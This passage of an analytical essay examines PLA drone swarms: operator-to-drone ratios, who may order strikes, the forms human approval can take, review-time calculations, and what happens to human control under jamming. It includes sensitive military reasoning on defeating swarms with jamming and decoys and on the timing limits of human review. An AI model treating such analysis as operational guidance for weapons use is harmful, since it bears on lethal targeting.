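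The accounts of the NUDT and Atlas claims do not link either ratio to experiments on operators, and 96 is also the number of drones that two launchers carry. NUDT and CETC may have unpublished operator data. If they do, the most useful details would be the task, the length of the mission and the definition of failure. A ratio measured during an hour of searching would not apply to a three-minute attack, even with the same operator and software.

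### Does human attention limit the use of mass?

If every drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many drones as it has trained pilots. Making drones cheaper or building them faster does not help beyond that point, because nobody is available to fly the extra aircraft. Commanders who want the advantages of mass, such as overwhelming air defences or searching a large area quickly, therefore need each person to direct many drones. PLA theorists who hope to win through quantity are relying on this as much as on low production costs.

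Adams makes a similar argument for civilian drones. Companies want one person to be responsible for 100 or more delivery drones, because large-scale delivery makes little business sense otherwise. She also describes firefighters who go into rugged country at night to burn undergrowth along a ridge before a wildfire reaches it. One person with several drones could do this work more effectively and keep the firefighters out of danger.

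Besides the operator's attention, interference between drones limits how large a swarm can be. Brown and Adams studied this interference during the American exercises. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team kept vehicles five metres apart in the launch area. Drones with blocked routes had to hover, which used up their short battery life. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which a swarm's total performance rose as it grew, then levelled off and fell as the vehicles got in each other's way. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, describe a similar pattern in supervision, where each additional vehicle adds less to the mission and eventually reduces the group's overall performance.

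Another argument against high ratios is that problems in war tend to occur at the same time. If jamming disturbs one drone in eight, 12 drones in a swarm of 96 need help, and at ten seconds each the last one waits just under two minutes. With 25 drones disturbed in a swarm of 200, the last one waits four minutes. Developers can shorten the queue by letting the software solve more problems itself, but the operator then has to trust more decisions that nobody has checked. Cummings and Mitchell warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what software suggests, and add that an operator in a new situation may not understand enough to tell whether the software is working correctly.

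Too much trust in the software can make a ratio look better than it is. Olsen and Goodrich found that neglect time depends on the user, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner, though they wrote that the effect of trust needed further study. If researchers measure neglect time by how long operators leave a drone alone, an operator who never questions the software will seem able to supervise almost any number of drones.

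Operators who supervise more drones also have fewer chances to find out whether their trust is justified. An operator who spends 70% of an hour on ten-second checks can make 252 of them. That is 63 checks per drone with four drones, between two and three with 96, and just over one with 200. An operator of four drones would probably notice if one often mistook tractors for military vehicles, but an operator of 200 might see each drone identify only one or two objects.

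Supporters could answer that 200 drones with the same software make the same kinds of mistake, so checking a few tells the operator a good deal about the rest. This is reasonable for frequent faults, but a small sample is likely to miss a rare mistake until the conditions that cause it arise, and because the drones share software, the mistake can then affect many of them at once. That is more serious in a strike, which cannot be undone, than in a building survey, where another flight can fill a gap in the map.

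Adams, who favours high ratios, also says that people will always have to be in the loop with such systems, partly to make sure, for ethical and safety reasons, that the system is doing the right thing. Her condition for high ratios makes that harder, because if a vehicle can go ten minutes without attention, its operator may not be looking at it when it makes a mistake.

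## Who in the PLA may order a swarm to strike?

An operator enters commands at a console, while a commander has the authority to order an attack. One person can do both jobs, but a ratio of 1:96 doesn't show whether the operator is also the commander. The operator could be a captain who chooses the targets or a technician who waits for a captain's order.

PLA writers expect people without command authority to work close to the drones. In *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*, Gertz summarises a 2025 report by Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng on how unmanned warfare affects political work, the Communist Party's activity within the armed forces. In the second part of the column, *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*, Gertz reports plans to place manufacturers' technicians in combat units and to organise civilian volunteers for unmanned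 reconnaissance. The technicians may have no right to order a strike, even if they know the console better than anyone else in the unit.

A high ratio can make central control easier. A general who wants to stop an attack by 96 separately piloted drones has to reach 96 pilots, but only one operator if the drones fly as a swarm. The same console could also give a lieutenant far more firepower than he or she would otherwise have. An army could therefore use a high ratio whether it keeps decisions at the top or delegates them.

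### The PLA Daily articles of 2026

Between 30 July and November 2026, PLA Daily ran at least four articles about letting frontline officers act on their own initiative more often, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post. DroneXL describes articles about frontline units in general, so applying them to drone swarms is an inference.

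According to the 30 July commentary, mission command is the "basic mode of distributed operations". Mission command is the Western practice of giving subordinates an objective and letting them choose the method. In the commentary's version, dispersed units that receive no real-time orders must decide for themselves while still carrying out their superior's intent. Mission command is about how one officer directs another, whereas command by intervention is about how a commander directs unmanned systems. Headquarters could let a captain choose the method, and the captain could still insist on approving everything the drones do.

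Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote in more detail on 18 October that rigid command arrangements in recent wars had made forces "miss opportunities" because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. Under their proposal, a unit at the front would automatically gain extra authority when a threat appears without warning, and would lose it when the situation calms down. For example, a company normally limited to strikes in its own valley might gain the right to strike in the next valley during a surprise attack, and lose it afterwards.

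This rule would raise a problem for a swarm that it does not raise for a rifle company, because drones launched under the wider authority may still be in the air when that authority ends. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour, the top speed reported for NUDT's Swarm II, covers more than eight kilometres in five minutes. Someone would have to decide whether such drones may finish their attacks, and recalling them would depend on a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

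Shi and Zhao were also concerned that command posts might not survive. Large, fixed ones are easy to find and hit with long-range precision weapons, so armies in recent wars have moved to smaller, mobile ones. A unit that already has authority to strike can keep fighting after the enemy destroys its headquarters, which is an advantage even if approval would normally take only seconds.

On 2 November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute wrote about Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system. According to NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, Delta combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images, then distributes targets to thousands of drones. Xu and Feng wrote that time "has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower" and that Ukrainian troops can strike without a further request if the target is inside their assigned area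 and they received the authority beforehand.

Finding a target and getting permission to attack it are separate steps in this account. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* describes a Delta user with 30 live video feeds. When software detects a probable vehicle in one of them, a person checks and classifies the object, then publishes it with its coordinates, the time, an image and the source, so that other units know where it is. Under the arrangement Xu and Feng describe, those units' right to attack it comes from the earlier delegation. If an army copied Delta's software but not the delegation, its units would see targets sooner but still have to wait for permission.

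Xu and Feng's article appeared on the newspaper's foreign-military page. It shows that PLA researchers find the Ukrainian practice worth studying, but it is weaker evidence of a plan for the PLA than Shi and Zhao's proposal.

Two other PLA Daily articles published the same day also deal mainly with foreign forces. Xu Fangming writes that infantry in Ukraine use small piloted drones to find targets and then guide a fire team to them, so a process that once took hours and several levels of coordination now takes minutes or seconds. In his view, this gives squads and individual soldiers unprecedented tactical autonomy. Wang Dongyang, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, writes that Ukraine's next priority is autonomous swarm coordination, in which a few operators command many drones alongside ground robots and sensors. He doesn't mention who would authorise the strikes.

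Wang also explains why the subject seems urgent to Chinese readers. He reports that in the exercise Combined Resolve 26-07, Ukrainian drones at first caused about 70% of a US armoured brigade's losses, and that the share fell below 30% after the Americans changed how they operated. These figures measure how effective the drones were in an exercise, not how much the delegation of authority contributed.

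### Party committees and political commissars

Shi and Zhao would keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. They argue that flexibility has "boundaries" and that delegation has limits. A landing on Taiwan would presumably count as a campaign, so a swarm in its first wave might get no delegated authority. The proposal fits a small swarm defending a frontline unit's own sector much better.

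The Party also has a say in command. According to DroneXL, a Party committee oversees major decisions inside a PLA unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Small Wars Journal's *Technology vs Mission Command* (2026), by two US Army lieutenants, lists a political officer even among the leaders of a rifle company, alongside the captain, a deputy commander and a senior non-commissioned officer. For a platoon, it lists only a lieutenant and a non-commissioned officer. The PLA's ground force wants drones in every squad, so some drone operators would work in units without their own political officer.

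In their 2025 report, Zhao and Zhang want the PLA to adopt drone warfare while the Party keeps control of military operations. The two aims are compatible if the Party committee makes its decisions early, since it would hardly have time to meet during a three-minute attack. The committee could approve the area, the period and the permitted targets before launch, and leave the commander to order individual strikes.

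PLA Daily takes a much firmer position on machines than on junior officers. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the newspaper for articles that explicitly give the final decision or responsibility to a human commander rather than to AI. The number of these articles rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number of AI-related articles rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. The usual argument is that only a human can bear responsibility for war.

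Lim counted phrases and did not interpret every article closely, but the newspaper publishes nothing without official authorisation, so the count is good evidence of the position the PLA wants to present. However, the rule that a human commander decides excludes software from final authority without specifying which commander has it. That commander could be a general in a theatre headquarters or a captain beside the launch truck.

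### Would junior officers get the authority, and use it?

American analysts generally doubt that the Party will let junior officers decide. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) describes a fundamental tension between PLA researchers' support for mission command and Beijing's preference for central political control. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) contrasts the PLA, which makes decisions from the top down, with Western armies, whose commanders have some freedom to adapt the plan as conditions change. ISW adds that the PLA's culture discourages innovation and departures from high-level directives.

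These doubts are mostly about the speed of decisions. Gertz quotes an analyst named Arostegui, who expects that forces willing to delegate more to forward systems may have "a decisive speed advantage" over PLA units slowed by political oversight and ethical reviews. Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* relays the judgment that a PLA that fully embraced mission command would probably perform better and decide faster. Both predictions assume that the side that delegates more also chooses its targets well, since deciding quickly is no advantage if it attacks the wrong vehicle.

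The two lieutenants in Small Wars Journal argue that the PLA's ground force is substituting drones and artificial intelligence for mission command. If they are right, swarms could reduce the pressure to delegate, because a senior officer with good sensors and one capable operator could act quickly without trusting anyone further down. This works only while headquarters survives and its communication links remain intact. The lieutenants recommend attacking Chinese headquarters persistently for this reason, and Shi and Zhao base their argument for giving units authority in advance on the same weakness.

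Tang, in *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, finds more room for junior commanders to decide for themselves than these assessments suggest. He examines two PLA Daily articles, from February 2025 and June 2026, on "battlefield execution", the ability of frontline commanders to turn a superior's intent into results. Higher levels would in principle set only the objectives, and each unit would choose its own tactics within clear limits on its authority to make decisions on the spot (临机处置权限). Tang finds this surprising because the PLA had tightened political control after purging senior officers, and because PLA writers in a separate 2025 discussion had put more emphasis on getting approval from above before changing a plan. He concludes that the PLA is still wavering between political control and operational need.

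The purges could affect delegation even if the rules do not change. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two more top commanders, which left the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, with two of its seven members. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and that acting officers fill nearly half. An acting commander who hopes for a permanent appointment has good reason to ask a superior before striking, even when allowed to act alone. But if the superior's post is vacant or temporarily filled, the answer may take longer.

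The doubts about delegation are based on the PLA's institutions and culture, not on observation of swarm units. They are strong reasons to expect reluctance to delegate, but a weaker basis for predicting what a brigade would do if it came under attack and lost contact with its headquarters.

### Regulations and trained operators

Delegated authority needs written limits and people trained to respect them. Between 2018 and 2023, PLA writers described shortages of both regulations and trained drone operators. The Central Military Commission issued a trial outline for joint operations in November 2020. Ming Pao (2020) reported that it was to be the top-level regulation in a new system of combat rules and would, among other things, clarify authority, responsibility and procedure. An outline at that level gives general guidance, so more detailed rules would have to settle who may release a swarm.

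The gap had evidently not closed by 2026. According to Tang, the June article on battlefield execution still called for standard manuals that cover a whole operation and set out responsibilities, authorities and rules of action. Tang expects specific regulations to limit what units can decide on the spot, which implies that units may not yet have settled limits. He also finds that the two articles explain what battlefield execution requires but show no clear progress towards it.

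Recent reports on training deal mainly with defence against drones. UA.News' *In China, a PLA brigade introduced mandatory anti-drone training* describes a jungle exercise in which a drone with a thermal camera found infantry hiding under vegetation and sent their coordinates to simulated artillery. The mission failed, and the brigade introduced new manuals, drills and compulsory classes. Units in at least four of the PLA's five theatre commands now train against drones. Dennis Blasko, a former US military attaché in Beijing, sees a force-wide effort but warns that units experimenting separately may duplicate each other's work and end up without standard procedures.

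The same danger would apply to swarms. If one brigade teaches its operators to wait for an order before every strike and another teaches them to attack anything on an approved list, a soldier who transfers between them could misunderstand a familiar instruction. In *China’s military commanders come under attack for outdated training*, Chan reports a broader complaint that the training of ground troops "has not kept up" with automated weapons. None of these reports gives the number of qualified swarm operators or describes their training, so the earlier shortage may have eased without any public sign.

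### Approval for each strike, or authority in advance

The PLA texts are consistent with two arrangements for a swarm. In one, the operator or the local commander asks a higher level to approve each strike. In the other, the higher level authorises strikes in advance for an area, a period or a type of target, for example armoured vehicles on a marked stretch of coast between 05:00 and 05:40. Both arrangements are inferred from what Chinese authors have written about frontline units, not from a published PLA rule on swarms.

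Shi and Zhao's complaint about approval "level by level" applies differently to a swarm. Suppose that a swarm finds n targets at once, that each request passes through L levels, and that each level handles one request at a time and takes t seconds over it. The last approval then arrives after

T = (L + n − 1) × t

The table uses the earlier illustration of 30 engagements and assumes 30 seconds per decision.

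| Arrangement | Wait for a single strike | Wait for the last of 30 strikes | Strikes approved within three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels approve each strike | 90 seconds | 16 minutes | 4 |
| One level approves each strike | 30 seconds | 15 minutes | 6 |
| Authority given in advance | None | None | 30 |

Removing two levels cuts the wait by two thirds for a single target but saves only one minute out of 16 for 30 targets, because most of the delay comes from deciding the cases one after another. Moving the decision down to a captain would barely speed up a mass attack if the captain still had to approve every strike individually. A commander who wanted all 30 strikes within three minutes would have to approve them as a group, share the decisions among several officers or give the authority in advance.

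When a commander authorises strikes in advance, there may be no particular target to examine yet, so whether this counts as reviewing a strike is a separate question. The wording of the order also matters more. If it permits attacks on "armoured vehicles", someone or something still has to decide that a particular object is one. In a rifle company a soldier would decide, but in a swarm it could be the operator or the software.

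Both arrangements could apply in one operation. Under Shi and Zhao's limits, headquarters could require units to request permission for every strike in the wider campaign, while a unit under sudden attack could use a swarm within its own sector on authority it already had. An operator with 96 drones might therefore need permission for some strikes but not others.

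## Does a human review each engagement?

Public Chinese sources do not establish whether a person examines each target before a swarm attacks it. Knowing who has the authority to strike does not answer the question, because "human approval" can describe an officer authorizing a strike after studying a live image of a vehicle, or hours before anyone has found the vehicle.

### Five forms of approval

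A commander can approve each strike, approve a list of identified targets, approve a type of target within an area, keep only a right of veto, or approve nothing after launch.

| Form of approval | What the human decides | What the human knows about the actual target |
|---|---|---|
| Each strike | Whether to attack this object now | What current pictures and reports show |
| A list of identified targets | Which known objects the swarm may attack | What each object looked like when it went on the list |
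| A type of target within an area | The description, the boundaries and the times | Only the description that the object is supposed to match |
| A right of veto | Whether to stop an attack that the software has announced | As much as with individual approval, but only if the human looks in time |
| None after launch | The objective and the moment of launch | Possibly nothing, since the swarm may find the target later |

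Approving each strike individually counts as review only if the human has enough information to judge the strike and enough time to refuse it. An operator who sees only the label "enemy command vehicle" and presses a button two seconds later has approved the strike without reviewing it.

Approving a list of targets can also count as review, but it suits fixed targets better than moving ones because the information goes out of date. Suppose an officer examines pictures of ten vehicles at 06:00 and the drones arrive at 06:20. A large radar will probably still be in the same place, but a truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour could be 13 kilometres away, and a bus could be where the truck was.

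When a commander approves a type of target within an area, such as "armoured vehicles", nobody has examined the object that a drone eventually attacks. Software decides which objects match the description. As a rough comparison from outside China, Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its target but relied on a map that a human had drawn. A person can use such a map to keep a drone away from a town, but it doesn't show them what the drone will find elsewhere.

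Under a right of veto, the software announces an attack and carries it out unless a person objects. This counts as review only for the targets the person examines in time to object.

A commander may give the swarm an objective, such as keeping an enemy from crossing a river, and let it choose what to attack without further approval. This corresponds to Li Jiafu's "outside the loop". A swarm that flies to ten targets an officer examined and approved before launch may look the same from outside, because nobody touches the controls after take-off in either case. The absence of human action in the last minutes of an attack is therefore weak evidence that nobody reviewed the targets.

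### How long would the reviews take?

If one person reviews targets one after another, the number of possible reviews is

R = W ÷ t

W is the attack window, from when the first target appears on the screen to the last moment the person can still stop an attack, and t is the time one review takes. If each review takes 30 seconds, a person can review ten targets in a five-minute window. The 30-second figure is an assumption, and a radar standing alone in a field might take less time and a truck parked between houses much more. At ten seconds per review, the same window allows 30 reviews, and at a minute it allows five.

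The number of targets depends on how the swarm attacks. If N is the number of drones, a the share that carry weapons and m the number of armed drones sent to each target, the number of engagements is

E = a × N ÷ m

and reviewing all of them takes E × t. The table uses invented swarms and 30 seconds per review.

| Drones | Armed drones | Armed drones per target | Targets | Time to review every target |
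|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 6 minutes |
| 96 | 96 | 1 | 96 | 48 minutes |
| 96 | 48 | 2 | 24 | 12 minutes |
| 96 | 96 | 9 or 10 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 60 | 2 | 30 | 15 minutes |
| 200 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 5 minutes |

In a five-minute window, an operator with 12 drones (first row) could not review every target, but an operator with 200 drones (last row) could. The two swarms of 96 in which every drone is armed have the same ratio, 1:96, but one needs almost ten times as much review time as the other.

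These times apply only if the operator does nothing else. If supervising the rest of the swarm takes 30% of the operator's time, they can complete only seven reviews in five minutes instead of ten. Three people working in parallel could review 30 targets in five minutes, and a developer could still advertise the swarm as having one operator if the other two only examined targets.

The attack window can also be much longer than the attack itself. EurAsian Times reports that in one use of Atlas proposed by Wang Yunfei, the drones circle over a target before a precise strike. A drone with an hour's endurance and a speed of 100 kilometres per hour needs 12 minutes to reach an area 20 kilometres away. That leaves 48 minutes there, exactly enough for 96 separate reviews at 30 seconds each. But this would work only if the enemy left the circling drones alone and the targets stayed put, and the last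 drone would attack as its fuel or battery ran out.

Wang's other main use for Atlas, overwhelming air defences from several directions, leaves much less time for human review. The drones have to arrive at nearly the same time, so they cannot circle while a person works through the targets. Officers could review fixed radar sites before launch and put them on a target list. If mobile launchers appeared during the attack, the swarm would have to wait for a review before attacking them or attack without one.

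Drones can launch faster than a reviewer can check each attack. If each Atlas drone attacked a different target, in launch order and three seconds apart, ten drones from one vehicle would arrive during a 30-second review, and 20 would arrive if two vehicles launched in parallel.

An enemy can add to a human reviewer's work by using decoys, a tactic that Chinese authors have studied. Ditter cites a 2022 PLA Daily article on how Azerbaijan converted old An-2 transport aircraft into drones to lure Armenian air defences into switching on their radars or firing, which exposed their positions. A defender on the ground could use dummies too. If 20 dummies stand among ten real targets and a person has to examine them all, the review takes 15 minutes instead of five. Software could examine many objects at once, so decoys make it more tempting to leave the choice to the software. But they also make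 a human check more useful, because one good dummy could fool every drone that runs the same recognition program.

### Evidence that a human reviews strikes

The clearest Chinese support for human involvement in strikes is Li Jiafu's "on the loop" level, at which a human intervenes when necessary, including for strikes. That wording could also describe a human who only has a veto. Li's article therefore shows that a PLA theorist singled out strikes, but it does not establish what swarm units are required to do.

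The China Aerospace Studies Institute found in 2025 that its Chinese sources stressed autonomy only for non-lethal functions. These would include keeping formation and searching an area, but not deciding to attack a vehicle. The institute cautioned that classified work may differ. This caveat weakens the finding considerably, because an army can publish a method for formation flight without revealing much but has good reason to keep its rules for releasing weapons secret. Open sources would therefore contain little about autonomous killing whether the PLA was avoiding it or secretly developing it.

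NUDT's remarks about jamming fit the institute's finding in NDTV's account, which has Xiang Xiaojia claiming only that jammed drones could still plan routes and search, both non-lethal tasks. *200 droni, 1 soldato*, in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, goes further. It reports that jammed drones switch to an autonomous offline mode in which they keep looking for targets and guide loitering munitions, weapons that circle until they have something to attack. Both outlets draw on CCTV and the South China Morning Post, so they are not independent sources, and NDTV's version stays closer to Xiang's own words. If the Italian version is right, a swarm with no link to a human could take part in a strike.

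People at the Atlas test could see the target before the drone hit it. In CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), an engineer named Zhang Wei announces that the swarm has "autonomously identified" the command vehicle, then invites viewers to watch the approach through the drone's camera. There was some time between the identification and the hit, so somebody could have reviewed the strike. The recording also shows an operator at work, but CCTV doesn't explain what the operator was doing or who approved the attack.

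A review was less necessary in this test than it would be in war, because the organisers had placed all three targets on the range themselves. Everybody present knew that the vehicle was a dummy enemy and that no civilians were beside it, so an operator who let the strike proceed would not have risked killing the wrong people. The test is therefore poor evidence of what the same operator would do, or have to do, near a real road.

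### Evidence that software decides

Between the identification and the hit, Zhang tells viewers, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." This is harder to reconcile with human approval. It could mean that the software decided to attack, or that a person gave the order and the drone then steered itself into the target, which is a much more limited kind of autonomy.

CCTV's written summary puts the identification before the opening of the launcher, so whoever ordered the launch could have looked at the identified vehicle first. In that case, ordering the launch would have meant approving a list with one target on it, and a human would have reviewed the engagement even if everything after take-off was autonomous. CCTV does not report who ordered the launch, or whether that person knew which vehicle the software had chosen.

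Companies other than the large state ones also sell software that chooses targets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a camera module that Xuzhou Shuotai Technology advertises with "autonomous target recognition" and recommends for a small strike quadcopter. The institute has trouble imagining a civilian market for the module and thinks the company is fairly small and probably looking for PLA contracts. Such a product makes it more plausible that a Chinese swarm could select targets without human help. However, a module that draws a box around a tank can help a human reviewer instead of replacing one.

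IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* describes HG-STR, an algorithm from research at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an that helps drones keep finding and destroying targets when jamming disrupts the links between them. The algorithm represents the battle as a network of points. Each drone's point contains its position, speed, remaining ammunition and earlier assignments. Each enemy target's point contains its location and how much more damage is needed to destroy it. Other points represent areas the swarm has yet to search. A compressed memory preserves earlier observations, so a drone that loses contact does not have to start again.

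In the tests, ten drones found and destroyed all their assigned targets in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres, or 1,000 square kilometres per drone. The researchers claim that the algorithm is the first with the potential for a "100 per cent kill rate". The information that IBTimes UK lists for the network includes nothing about a human's permission. A unit could still require drones to wait for approval before firing, but each wait would lengthen the mission, and the researchers present a shorter total flight distance as one of the algorithm's advantages.

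The word "assigned" could mean that a human reviewed the targets before launch. An officer may have examined each target and approved a list, or may have approved only a type of target by ordering the swarm to destroy every enemy vehicle in the area. In both cases the algorithm starts from objects that somebody or something has already classified as enemy, and a high kill rate does not measure how often that classification is right. With one operator, the swarm would have a ratio of 1:10, which looks modest beside 1:96, but the operator might have no part in any strike.

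Senior Colonel Wu Minwen of NUDT has written that "algorithmization" gives swarms abilities beyond those of a human operator. Ditter quotes Wu's definition of the term as "handing over the processing of large amounts of information to algorithms and microprocessors". Processing information includes recognising targets, so Wu's argument supports letting software select targets, but it does not extend to permission to fire. Wu has also written that uncrewed forces will work with crewed ones, including in strikes, and will not make them obsolete.

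American analysts writing in 2025 and 2026 describe a general movement towards autonomy but report little about whether a human approves each engagement. In a December assessment, the U.S. Army Transformation and Training Command (2025) wrote that the PLA wants AI-driven autonomy to improve situational awareness and "decrease human cognitive burden". A console that sorted images and showed an officer the ten most important would reduce that burden, but so would a swarm that needed no input from the officer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects artificial intelligence to let the PLA use more drones without more people, and perhaps with fewer. If reviewers work at the same speed, more armed drones and fewer people will leave less time to review each target, unless the additional drones attack the same targets.

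According to DroneXL, the soldier in the NUDT test sets objectives and monitors, while algorithms handle flight paths, collision avoidance and task distribution. DroneXL does not assign strike approval to either.

### What happens to review when the link fails?

Once an enemy jams the link to the drones, the operator can neither approve another strike nor stop one. Drones that need approval for each strike should then stop attacking, but drones that attack unless somebody objects will continue, in effect without human approval. A list of targets or an approved area remains valid, but nobody can remove a target if, for example, a school bus parks beside it.

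In their accounts of the Atlas and NUDT tests, CCTV, NDTV and Il Giornale do not mention the drones holding fire when they lose contact with the operator. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes the engineers' claim that the drones can complete the mission "even with zero signal". This does not establish that they can attack without human approval, because the mission could be a search, or a strike on ten targets that an officer had examined before launch.

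On He and colleagues' test platform, a drone resumes an interrupted task when the jamming ends, which is closer to a pause. But this rule applies to tasks in general, so it is weak evidence about armed drones in combat.

Developers have a military reason to avoid a simple hold-fire rule. If every drone stopped attacking when its link failed, an enemy could defeat the swarm with jamming alone. A compromise would let the drones attack only the targets a person had approved before the link failed. Suppose an operator reviewing ten targets at 30 seconds each approves the first six, then loses contact after three minutes. The swarm would attack those six and leave the other four. This would protect the attack against jamming without giving up review, but the published accounts of Atlas and the NUDT test do not indicate that either swarm works this way.

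Even without jamming, a drone can fly too far from its operator for human review. Il Giornale gives the drones of Swarm II an operating range of about 150 kilometres. With a 100-kilometre data link, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls atypical for a civilian drone, such a drone would fly the last 50 kilometres out of contact. At 100 kilometres per hour, the operator would be unable to veto its actions for half an hour. Other drones could relay the signal unless the enemy shot them down.

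DroneXL points out that no human could manage 200 flight paths if the automation failed mid-mission. The operator could still stop a strike without flying each drone, by ordering the whole swarm to turn back, if the link worked and the drones obeyed. But a fault in the automation could also affect how the drones respond to that order.

### Does a high ratio rule out review, or a named operator guarantee it?

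A ratio of one operator to 96 drones does not by itself rule out human review of each strike. The 96 drones could attack only ten targets, or most of them could carry cameras and jammers. The reviews could also take place before launch, or be done by people whom the ratio does not count. But in some attacks, one person could not review every strike. If the drones hit 96 separate targets within five minutes of finding them, a single reviewer would have about three seconds per target.

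The published accounts of the Atlas test describe a strike on one vehicle, which a single person could easily have reviewed. They don't give the number of targets, the share of armed drones or the attack window for an attack by 96 drones. A critic would need those figures to make a stronger case.

Having a named operator also doesn't prove that a human remains in control of the strikes. An operator might start the mission and then watch it, as in Il Giornale's account of a person following dozens of aircraft on a screen. The operator reviews a strike only if they examine the particular target and can stop the attack in time. The console might not have a button for refusing an individual strike.

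Footage of an operator refusing a strike would be much better evidence of human review than footage of a hit. If the software proposed attacking the wrong one of three vehicles and the operator stopped it, viewers would know that the operator could see the vehicles, had enough time to decide and was able to veto the attack. A successful strike would look the same whether the operator had approved it, failed to notice it or had no say in it.

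### Who is responsible for a swarm's strikes?

PLA Daily's argument that only a human can bear responsibility for war is the closest thing to an ethical rule for swarm strikes in the Chinese writing discussed here. It does not require a human to examine each target, because a person can be responsible for an attack without having done so. Under all five forms of approval, a person launches the swarm and could be held responsible for everything it does.

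The responsible person does make a different decision under each form of approval. Suppose a swarm destroys a bus that its software mistook for an armoured vehicle. If an operator approved the strike, investigators can ask what the picture showed and why the operator accepted it. If the bus was standing where a listed truck had been, the fault may lie with whoever let the list go out of date. If a commander had approved strikes on all armoured vehicles in the area, the commander never made a judgment about the bus, so investigators would have to ask whether the area was suitable and whether the commander knew how often the software made such mistakes.

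Chinese engineers and officers who write about swarms tend to treat software errors as problems of performance or security. Liang describes five capabilities by which CETC's institute would judge swarms, and none covers whether a commander can explain afterwards why the swarm attacked a particular object. Wu Minwen warns that an opponent could decipher the algorithms, and proposes better encryption. In the passages Ditter cites, Wu does not discuss what this would mean for responsibility. An enemy who knows how the software identifies targets could make a civilian vehicle resemble one. If the swarm then attacked the vehicle, the commander who released it would share the blame with the enemy and perhaps with the designers.

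A right of veto makes it easiest to blame the wrong person. If an operator has time to examine only ten of 30 announced attacks and vetoes none, an investigator might conclude that the operator accepted all 30, having been present and able to stop them. But nobody could have reviewed all 30 in the time available, and the officer who assigned one person to the task could have worked that out before launch.
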